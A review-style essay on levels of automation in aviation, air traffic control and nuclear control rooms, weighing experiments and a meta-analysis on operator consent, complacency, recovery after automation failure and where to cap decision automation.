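Requiring the operator's consent doesn't catch every kind of error. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents in which the automation needed their consent before acting. Each descent contained a conflict. Either the clearance itself was incompatible with what the flight required, or the automation would carry out an acceptable clearance in an inappropriate way. Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and did worst with the second kind. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more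 than they expected.

Olson gives the example of some flight computers that delete all the altitude restrictions stored for the descent when the pilot changes the landing runway. This makes sense if the new runway means approaching from the opposite direction, but not if the controller has only moved the aircraft to a parallel runway and still expects it to meet the restrictions. The pilot deliberately enters the new runway and checks its number, but nothing in that process draws her attention to the deleted altitudes. The designer should therefore make the operator confirm the consequences of the instruction as well as its wording, for instance by displaying the old and new descent profiles together.

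Manual entry also creates errors. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, had clearance to fly directly to a point called Rozo. They entered "R" in the flight computer, but that was the code for a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost completely around while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to realise they were off course. The aircraft then hit high ground. Loading the correct clearance automatically would have prevented the entry error.

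Typing also adds to the pilot's workload, much of it in the busy minutes of arrival. Parasuraman and colleagues accept this extra work where a wrong decision would be serious, but a designer can reduce it by limiting the manual step to the items where it is useful. For example, a pilot could set a new altitude by hand, since it is one number that she can compare with her present altitude. She would probably mistype a route of twelve waypoints, so the computer could load it and she would then check it on a map.

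Niehaus and colleagues give a reason not to apply the rule too widely. They warn, on occupational health grounds, against jobs in which technology controls employees and leaves them with high demands and few resources. An operator who spends all day entering a computer's decisions could easily end up in such a job. Niehaus and colleagues would rather use AI to help people gather and process information and make decisions, which is close to the 2000 advice. Keeping a deliberate act is a precaution for systems in which decisions have to be highly automated, but it is a poor reason to automate them.

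### Leaving weapon release to the pilot

Weapon release is an obvious place for a deliberate human act. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested how a pilot's other work changes when the computer takes over that last step.

Twelve professional pilots in a simulator followed a path through the sky, corrected faults on a set of lights and gauges, and dealt with targets on the ground. In some trials, they did everything by hand. With partial automation, the computer found and identified each target and chose the weapon, but the pilot released it. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

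| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in following the path | Best with full automation, then partial automation, then manual |
| Time to respond to lights and gauges | 3.28 seconds with partial automation, 3.81 seconds with full automation |
| Self-rated workload | No significant difference |

Hancock had expected pilots to find full automation more stressful, because they remained responsible for a release they didn't control. The ratings didn't support this, but he suggests that responsibility affected where the pilots looked. Under full automation, the computer might fire while a pilot was attending to something else, so pilots kept watching the centre of the screen and responded more slowly to the lights and gauges in the corner. Under partial automation, they could safely look away because nothing would fire until they agreed.

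This benefit is different from error trapping and could apply well beyond weapons. A controller who knows that the computer won't send an instruction without her approval can finish a telephone call before checking the instruction. At level 6, she has to keep checking for decisions that will take effect if she does nothing.

Hancock concludes that the results support leaving the release to the pilot, but the results are mixed. Pilots followed the path better when the computer did everything, and their response times to the lights and gauges didn't differ significantly between the manual trials and either form of automation. The experiment was also small, and each automated trial lasted only six minutes. Its design didn't allow a statistical comparison of targeting errors between partial and full automation, so it can't show how many wrong releases the pilots would have prevented. The harm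 a wrong release could do is a better argument for a human decision, and it doesn't depend on a half-second difference in responding to a gauge.

### Air traffic control, stage by stage

For future air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend high levels of information automation. They would allow a high level of decision automation only when the risk is low. Otherwise, they would let the computer suggest a preferred option but not carry it out. The table covers one air traffic control tool for each stage. Its ceilings follow their advice, and its verdicts are based on the evidence for each criterion.

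| | Information acquisition | Information analysis | Decision selection | Action implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Display that highlights urgent flights | Conflict predictor | Adviser that resolves conflicts | Data link that sends instructions |
| Proposed level | High | High | Level 6: acts unless the controller vetoes | High: one key sends the instruction |
| Workload | Less searching | Less predicting, if alerts are mostly useful | Less planning, but vetoes need watching | Less speaking and typing |
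| Situation awareness | Preserved if all flights stay visible | May improve | Likely to fall | Depends on who chose the instruction |
| Complacency | Controller may neglect flights without a highlight | Controller may miss conflicts that the tool misses | Controller may miss a veto | Controller may send bad advice unread |
| Skill loss | Scanning may fade | Predicting conflicts may fade | Resolving conflicts may fade | Small |
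| Reliability and cost of errors | Acceptable if controllers know what it misses | Acceptable if they can check the flight paths | Too costly while the controller is the backup | A bad instruction may take effect at once |
| Ceiling | High | High | Level 4, or higher for low-risk decisions | High for the controller's own instructions; a separate step for the computer's |

The conflict adviser fails all three decision questions. A wrong instruction could cause a collision, so the risk isn't low unless errors are extremely rare. The controller usually has minutes to respond, and TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, already covers the last seconds. She will also have to separate the aircraft herself if the adviser fails. The proposed level therefore drops from 6 to 4.

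Some other decisions in the same control room can have a higher level of automation, such as when to hand a flight to the next sector, at least when no other aircraft are near. If the computer hands the flight over slightly early, two controllers may have to talk to each other, but nobody is in danger. Each kind of decision should therefore have its own ceiling, because a single limit for all "controller decisions" would be too strict for handoffs or too loose for conflicts.

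The last column shows a problem with combining level 4 and a one-key data link. At level 4, the controller is supposed to decide for herself after seeing the computer's recommendation. If one key both accepts the recommendation and sends it to the aircraft, level 4 is hard to distinguish from level 5, where the computer acts once she approves. To keep the automation from exceeding level 4, the designer could have her select the aircraft and enter the new altitude or heading before sending it. One key is enough for an instruction she has worked out without the computer, because she has already thought about it.

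Existing systems are mostly well below these ceilings. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) states that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, and that current tools predict paths and identify conflicts without suggesting what to do. Arrival managers that advise controllers how to space aircraft are a partial exception. *Solution space path planning* (2026) attributes the small number of decision tools in use to controllers' limited acceptance of them. The low levels of automation in today's control rooms therefore don't show that designers followed the 2000 advice.

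### Automating the simple flights first

The prototype closest to automating controllers' decisions, ARGOS at Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, takes a different approach. According to de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, the centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, and plans to automate the control of simple, routine flights completely while controllers keep the complex ones. In January 2026, ARGOS was still under development and not yet in operation.

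In *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC*, Peter Hendrickx, the centre's head of air traffic management development, argues that if designers gradually automate more functions for all traffic, they inevitably reach a stage where computers make most decisions and operators monitor them. Maastricht wants to avoid that stage by introducing full automation early for a restricted kind of traffic and then expanding it. For complex traffic, automation helps controllers make decisions and carry them out. EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* describes a system that displays the conflict-free solutions, proposes the best ones and carries them out by itself only under certain conditions, such as night traffic.

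For complex flights, this is roughly consistent with a ceiling of level 4. For simple flights it goes far beyond that, because no human deliberately acts before execution. Maastricht could defend this with the low-risk exception, because simple traffic gives the computer fewer chances to be wrong. The prototype's requirements also add a margin to predicted separations. Aircraft must be 5 nautical miles apart now, 6 one minute ahead and 8 eight minutes ahead, presumably because longer predictions are less certain.

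But a collision between two simple flights is as serious as any other, so the low-risk argument depends entirely on how rare errors are. Hendrickx describes full automation as a system supervised by itself and a few engineers, which also leaves open who would take over separating the aircraft if the system stopped working at night. If a controller would, the designer has to prove that the controller could manage many flights she hasn't been following.

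Dividing the work by flight does have an advantage over dividing it by stage. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* argues that controllers who fully handle some flights keep their skills and stay involved, whereas dividing functions can leave them out of the loop. In *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024) suggest that dividing functions may be the wrong approach, because it makes the person and the machine work in sequence.

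But when a computer and a controller share airspace, someone has to decide which of them will move an aircraft if a flight under the computer's control is about to meet one under the controller's. A flight that was simple when it entered the sector may also become complex when another pilot asks to climb through its path. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* presents a program that sorts incoming flights mainly by how many interactions with other traffic it predicts for each one. In the four-stage model, this sorting is a separate decision that needs its own ceiling, because a wrongly sorted flight loses the protection of the level 4 limit.

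Controllers may not stick to the sorting either. In an experiment by de Rooij, Borst and colleagues (2021), controllers trusted the automation but mostly ignored its suggestions about which flights to give it. They handed over most flights once the flights had a direct, conflict-free route, and kept those that needed a change of level or an unusual route. In the 2024 study, de Rooij and colleagues found that almost all controllers departed from the initial allocation, partly because the automation had limited abilities and gave limited feedback. A designer who sets a ceiling by type of flight therefore has to test which flights controllers hand over. If controllers hand over nearly all flights, they end up monitoring highly automated decisions, which Maastricht set out to avoid.

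### Criteria without weights

The questions produce a clear ceiling when the test results agree. The results often conflict, though, and Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no weights for the criteria.

Hancock met this problem in the weapon-release experiment. Full automation made pilots better at following the path but slower to respond to the gauges. He asks how many milliseconds of response time would offset a given tracking error, and points out that the answer depends on the real operation. An aircraft flying low over hills needs accurate tracking, while one cruising high with an unreliable engine may benefit more from a quick response to a gauge.

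Two careful teams can therefore disagree even about the same control room. Suppose both test an adviser for resolving conflicts at level 4 and at level 6. They agree on the results and score them from 0 to 10, where a higher score is better for the controller. (The scores are invented.)

| Criterion | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Workload in heavy traffic | 4 | 8 |
| Situation awareness | 8 | 6 |
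| Complacency | 7 | 6 |
| Skill loss | 7 | 6 |
| Total with equal weights | 26 | 26 |

One team has studied the centre's incident reports and found that most incidents happened when controllers were overloaded. It gives workload 40 per cent of the weight and each of the other criteria 20 per cent. Level 6 then scores 6.8 and level 4 scores 6.0, so the team sets the ceiling at level 6. The other team is more worried about the adviser failing. It gives workload 10 per cent and each of the other criteria 30 per cent. Level 4 then scores 7.0 and level 6 scores 6.2, so this team sets the ceiling at level 4.

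The burden of proof ought to favour the second team, since the controller may have to take over. But suppose 20 controllers faced a surprise failure at level 6 and all took over in time. The first team may consider this sufficient proof, while the second can reply that a test this small can't rule out a dangerous failure rate. Parasuraman and colleagues say who has to provide the evidence but not how much is enough.

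Expected-cost calculations can settle part of such a dispute by expressing errors and effort in the same unit, but somebody still has to put a value on each. Weighted totals can also let a large improvement in workload make up for a failed takeover, so both teams should reject any level that fails the takeover test before they add up the scores. They should also agree on the weights and the amount of evidence before they see the results, when neither knows which choice will favour its preferred design. If they still disagree, a reviewer can use the weights to see exactly where. In this case, level 6 has the highest total whenever workload gets more than a quarter of the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally, so the teams can argue about whether workload deserves that much weight instead of repeating the tests.

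## Whether experiments support the ceilings

The advice in the previous section allows more automation of information than of decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues justified this partly by arguing that a wrong recommendation harms an operator's performance more than wrong information does. In 2000 they based that claim on one experiment that compared the two directly.

### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

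The experiment, by Crocoll and Coury (1990), used a simulated air-defence task in which people identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some participants received information about a target's status, some a recommendation, and some both. The aid was sometimes wrong, and its errors reduced performance more among participants given a recommendation than among those given only status information.

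A likely reason is that someone told that an aircraft is probably hostile still has to decide whether to fire, and may look at other evidence first, whereas someone told to fire can obey without considering what the aircraft is. But the two aids differed little in this task, because "hostile" already suggests firing.

Sarter and Schroeder made a similar comparison with pilots in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both aids helped when they were accurate, but pilots with inaccurate aids did worse than those with no aid. They did particularly badly with the command display, and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

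Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose how to engage targets in a simulated command-and-control task. They compared one form of information automation with three forms of decision automation, at 80 and 60 per cent reliability. At the higher reliability, the aid's occasional errors reduced decision accuracy more under all three forms of decision automation than under information automation. At the lower reliability, errors reduced accuracy under both information and decision automation. The advantage of information automation therefore appeared when people had more reason to trust the aid, which fits the research on complacency.

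These were small experiments, but they agree across three different tasks. They are reasonable evidence that bad advice does more harm than bad information.

The experiments are much weaker evidence for a ceiling at level 4. A command display is at level 4 if it recommends one action and the pilot may ignore it. The 2000 advice permits this level even for high-risk decisions, but the extra harm in the icing experiment occurred at that level. A designer who relied on that experiment alone would give the operator information and no recommendation. Sarter and Schroeder similarly suggest that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

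An aid does not have to be perfectly reliable for its recommendations to give better average results than information. Let G be the benefit of having a recommendation instead of information when the aid is right, and L the extra loss when it is wrong. If the aid is right in a share r of cases, the recommendation gives the better average result when rG exceeds (1 − r)L, which is equivalent to r exceeding L / (G + L).

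In an invented example, pilots with a status display handle 80 per cent of cases correctly when the display is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. With a command display, they handle 90 and 30 per cent. G, the gain from the command display when it is right, is then 10 points, and L, the loss when it is wrong, is 30. The command display is therefore better on average if it is right more than 75 per cent of the time. If the mistakes pilots make after wrong commands are also more dangerous, so that L is effectively 90, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. The experiments suggest that L is above zero, but designers have to measure G and L for their own tasks.

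### Eighteen experiments combined

A meta-analysis published in 2014 looked at a wider range of designs. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes how they selected 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Higher levels and later stages both count as a higher degree. They expected more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while the machine works, but to leave people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when it fails. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

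Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so the meta-analysts used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation and by result. Designs whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings one pair of designs at a time. It is 1 if every pair is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. If the least automated of three designs performs worst and the middle one performs best, two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

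The table shows the average for each measure. "Return-to-manual performance" is how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed completely.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Individual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 5 negative, 3 at or near zero, 1 positive |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | 0.29 | 3 positive, 5 zero |
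| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

All the averages are in the predicted direction, but only the one for routine performance comes from consistent results. The averages also don't measure how much automation helped or harmed people. An experiment that compares two designs and finds a significant difference scores 1 or −1, whether the difference was two seconds or two minutes. An experiment can also score 0 despite a large effect if it was too small to detect it.

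The significance tests were lenient. They were one-tailed, so they counted only results in the predicted direction, and their printed critical values appear to be for a 10 per cent test instead of the usual 5 per cent. For routine performance, the printed value is 1.341, but a one-tailed 5 per cent test requires 1.753.

Routine performance easily passes both tests, with a test statistic of 4.03. Return-to-manual performance also passes the stricter test, at 2.18 against a required 1.86, although a two-tailed test would give a probability of about 0.06. Situation awareness narrowly fails the stricter test, at 1.809 against a required 1.812. Workload fails even the lenient test, and its printed test statistic corresponds to a probability of about 0.11 rather than the printed 0.056.

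The meta-analysts also defined situation awareness unusually broadly. Besides direct measures such as SAGAT, they counted errors that suggested a loss of awareness, including following the automation's wrong advice. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not know what is happening, but she may also know the readings and trust the computer's judgment over her own. Counting such errors as lost awareness risks the same circularity as inferring complacency from a missed failure.

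### The claimed boundary between analysis and action selection

The most direct evidence on the ceilings comes from a further analysis of six of the experiments, whose designs differed in whether automation stopped at information analysis or went on to action selection. In these six, the average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 overall. The meta-analysts concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once automation takes over some or all of the choice of action. They attributed this to the generation effect, in which people remember more about actions they chose themselves.

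If such a boundary exists, it lies close to where the 2000 model implies. A designer could raise the level of automation in the two information stages with comparatively little effect on recovery, but should be wary of raising it in the later stages.

However, only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. The figure of −0.90 is the average of their scores, −1 and −0.82. Both experiments came from the same three researchers and used simulated process control. All three comparisons of information with recommendations described above come from the other four experiments, so they do not contribute to that figure.

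Those three comparisons tested a different kind of failure. An operator whose aid gives wrong advice first has to notice the error, while one whose aid stops working may know at once but has to do the job without it. A designer can't assume that the same boundary applies to both kinds of failure.

The meta-analysts also found the boundary by searching the results for patterns. They looked at training, expertise, the number of tasks and display design too, but none of these explained the differences. With so many possible explanations and so few experiments, one could fit by chance. Systems that automate a later stage usually automate the earlier ones too, so the experiments may have compared a little automation with a lot. The degree of automation is also only a ranking, so nobody can say whether the step across the boundary is larger than the steps on either side.

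Kaber and Endsley's experiment with coloured boxes suggests that stages other than action selection also matter. Students recovered badly at level 3, where they made all the choices and the computer only carried them out. The meta-analysts themselves advise keeping people involved in both choosing and carrying out actions if recovery is a serious concern. This advice is stricter than the 2000 model, which allows a high level of action automation when a person makes the decisions.

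One of the 18 experiments, which the meta-analysts used before it was published, clearly shows the expected trade-off. Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) had 36 people operate a simulated robotic arm with automation that recommended camera views and helped control the arm's path. The later the stage of automation, the more it improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but performance suffered severely when it failed.

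Li and colleagues recommend a medium stage of automation as a compromise. The meta-analysis casts doubt on this as a general rule, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk of poorer recovery. The two positions are compatible if "medium" means the best balance for a particular job, rather than a level at which automation adds no risk.

### Recovery in simulated air traffic control

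A more recent experiment tested recovery in the kind of work the 2000 paper addressed. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, divided 204 students equally between two forms of automation. Each student controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions, which included 30 conflicts between aircraft.

With the lower degree of automation, the computer highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would have passed each other safely, so the student had to work out which were in conflict and intervene. With the higher degree, the computer resolved conflicts itself by making one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. Both versions handled 24 of the 30 conflicts correctly, a reliability of 80 per cent, and missed the same six.

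| Measure | Higher degree compared with lower degree |
|---|---|
| Time to resolve a missed conflict | 12.1 seconds longer (d = 0.46) |
| Share of missed conflicts resolved | No significant difference (p = 0.14) |
| Workload | No significant difference (p = 0.08) |
| False alarms about aircraft that would pass safely | Fewer (d = 0.63) |
| Trust in the automation | Higher (d = 0.95) |

The d values are standardised differences, like those in the driving research. If recovery times follow a bell curve, a d of 0.46 means that a randomly chosen student with the higher degree would take longer than one with the lower degree about 63 per cent of the time. Under the meta-analysis's scoring, this delay would still have counted as −1, the most extreme result possible.

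The danger of a 12-second delay depends on how much time the operator has. The controller in the first section's example had a 20-second margin, so the delay would use up more than half of it. If she had noticed the conflict ten minutes ahead, the delay would hardly matter.

The experiment can't show where the boundary is, because the two versions differed at more than one stage. One highlighted possible conflicts, while the other chose a solution and carried it out. A third group, whose computer recommended a solution but left the student to enter it, would help show which step caused the delay.

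Practice may also explain some of the difference. Students with the lower degree of automation had to resolve every conflict themselves, while the others had to resolve only the six that the computer missed, so by the last session the first group had done the manual procedure many more times. The automation caused this gap in practice, but regular drills might reduce it without a change in the level of automation.

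With the lower degree of automation, however, students intervened more often when aircraft would have passed safely. In a real control room, these needless instructions would add work for both controllers and pilots.

Griffiths and colleagues also asked students every three minutes how they were feeling. When a student's workload was one point above her own average on a ten-point scale, her odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Giving an operator more to do may keep her practised, but it can make her worse at recovering if it overloads her. Such results don't always replicate. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, increased trust went with slower recovery under the higher degree of automation. In the later experiment, trust had no significant effect under that degree, and across both groups increased trust went with resolving more of the missed conflicts.

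### How little comes from professionals

A student who learned a task that morning may respond to a failure differently from a controller with years of experience. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning present the results of those four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*.

| Participants | Effect of more automation on routine performance | Effect on return-to-manual performance | Effect on situation awareness |
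|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots flying in icing conditions | Better | Not measured | Not measured |
| Air traffic controllers | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Active-duty military personnel supervising several drones | No significant difference | Not measured | No significant difference |
| Military personnel new to a drone-routing task | Worse | Not measured | No significant difference |

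Only one experiment, with air traffic controllers, provides evidence on how well professionals returned to manual work, and it found no significant difference. A single nonsignificant result can't rule out an effect, so the effect on professionals remains unknown.

The simulator study of pilots that Olson described and Di Flumeri and colleagues' experiment with Italian controllers both suggest that expertise doesn't fully protect people. Neither compared recovery from a complete breakdown across several degrees of automation, so they support the concern but don't show how recovery changes from one level to the next.

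### The nuclear control-room dispute

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning report an experiment in which licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. A computerised procedure system gave them different degrees of help. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

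Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The automation did not fail. A valve in the plant did, while the computer continued to help the crew.
- The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which plant readings were important, without asking for the current values.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they were more out of the loop at higher degrees of automation.
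- With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- It had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.

The objection about the valve is convincing. A system that helps crews manage faults may well improve their response to a faulty valve, but that doesn't show how they would cope without the system. The result is still useful to designers, because control room crews must handle plant faults, and more automation did not measurably impair their ability to do so.

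The objection about awareness is also fair. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. But the meta-analysis also used indirect measures of awareness, so neither side has clear evidence.

David Kaber had raised broader doubts in 2018. He questioned models based on human information processing and was concerned that experiments on levels of automation give inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he would still keep the levels, because they are handy and designers have nothing better, but would try to make them more precise. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that greater precision would improve the predictions, and they think researchers should at least consider abandoning the framework.

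Wickens and colleagues call the lumberjack effect's relevance to complex work an open issue, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence. Designers therefore can't yet predict from a profile how well professional operators will recover, and have to test them instead.

### Levels in practical use

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe practitioners' attempts to use levels. According to a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, several airlines began with policies that arranged cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. They learned from experience that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in ways that don't fit a single hierarchy. The airlines then let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

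At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anybody had found levels of automation useful, and nobody said yes. The discussion had covered the original ten levels and Endsley and Kaber's scale.

The airlines' experience counts against a single scale of automation and is compatible with a separate level for each function. The response at one workshop is weaker evidence, but it suggests that engineers can be familiar with a scale that doesn't help them design anything.

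Jamieson and Skraaning also see a difficulty with separate scales. If researchers divide automation by stage and by system function, and let the levels change during use, they may only describe each system individually and make no general predictions. A detailed profile can help describe a design, but it is not evidence that the designer can predict how people will perform with it.

### Which claims survive

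The benefit for routine performance has the best support, but the military personnel who were new to the drone task did worse with more automation. Designers should therefore test routine performance before they accept any of the drawbacks.

The claim that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information also holds, mainly for aids that are usually right. It justifies more caution about automating decisions than about automating information. But highly automated information can still be unsafe, since inaccurate aids of both kinds worsened pilots' performance in the icing experiment. The conditions on reliability, raw data and known error rates are therefore still necessary.

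The choice of level 4 as a ceiling remains a matter of judgment. None of the three comparisons of information with advice tested level 4 against level 6. The danger that an operator will miss the chance to veto and the evidence on complacency are reasons to prefer level 4, but no experiment described here shows that it is low enough. Where errors have severe consequences and the aid is only moderately reliable, the designer should compare a level 4 aid with one that gives only information.

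The general trade-off between routine performance and recovery from automation failures is still a reason for caution, especially with newly trained operators. Its size in professional work is uncertain. The proposed boundary between analysis and action selection is plausible but needs a direct test.

The original advice concentrates on who makes the decision, and its high ceiling for action implementation may allow too much automation when the operator will have to take over the physical task after a failure. In such cases, the designer should test whether the operator recovers better if she does part of the task herself.

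An experiment could test the ceilings more directly by giving controllers four versions of the same conflict adviser: one that only predicts conflicts, one that recommends a solution for the controller to enter, one that sends the solution if the controller approves it, and one that sends it unless the controller vetoes it. The prediction software and the traffic would stay the same. In some trials the adviser would give a wrong answer, and in others it would stop working. Researchers would measure how many errors went uncorrected, how many conflicts the controllers resolved after the adviser stopped working, and how long they took to resolve them. If most of the harm appeared when the adviser went from predicting conflicts to recommending solutions, level 4 would be too high for risky decisions. If most of it appeared only when the adviser could act without approval, the result would support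 the 2000 ceiling, which currently has no experimental support.
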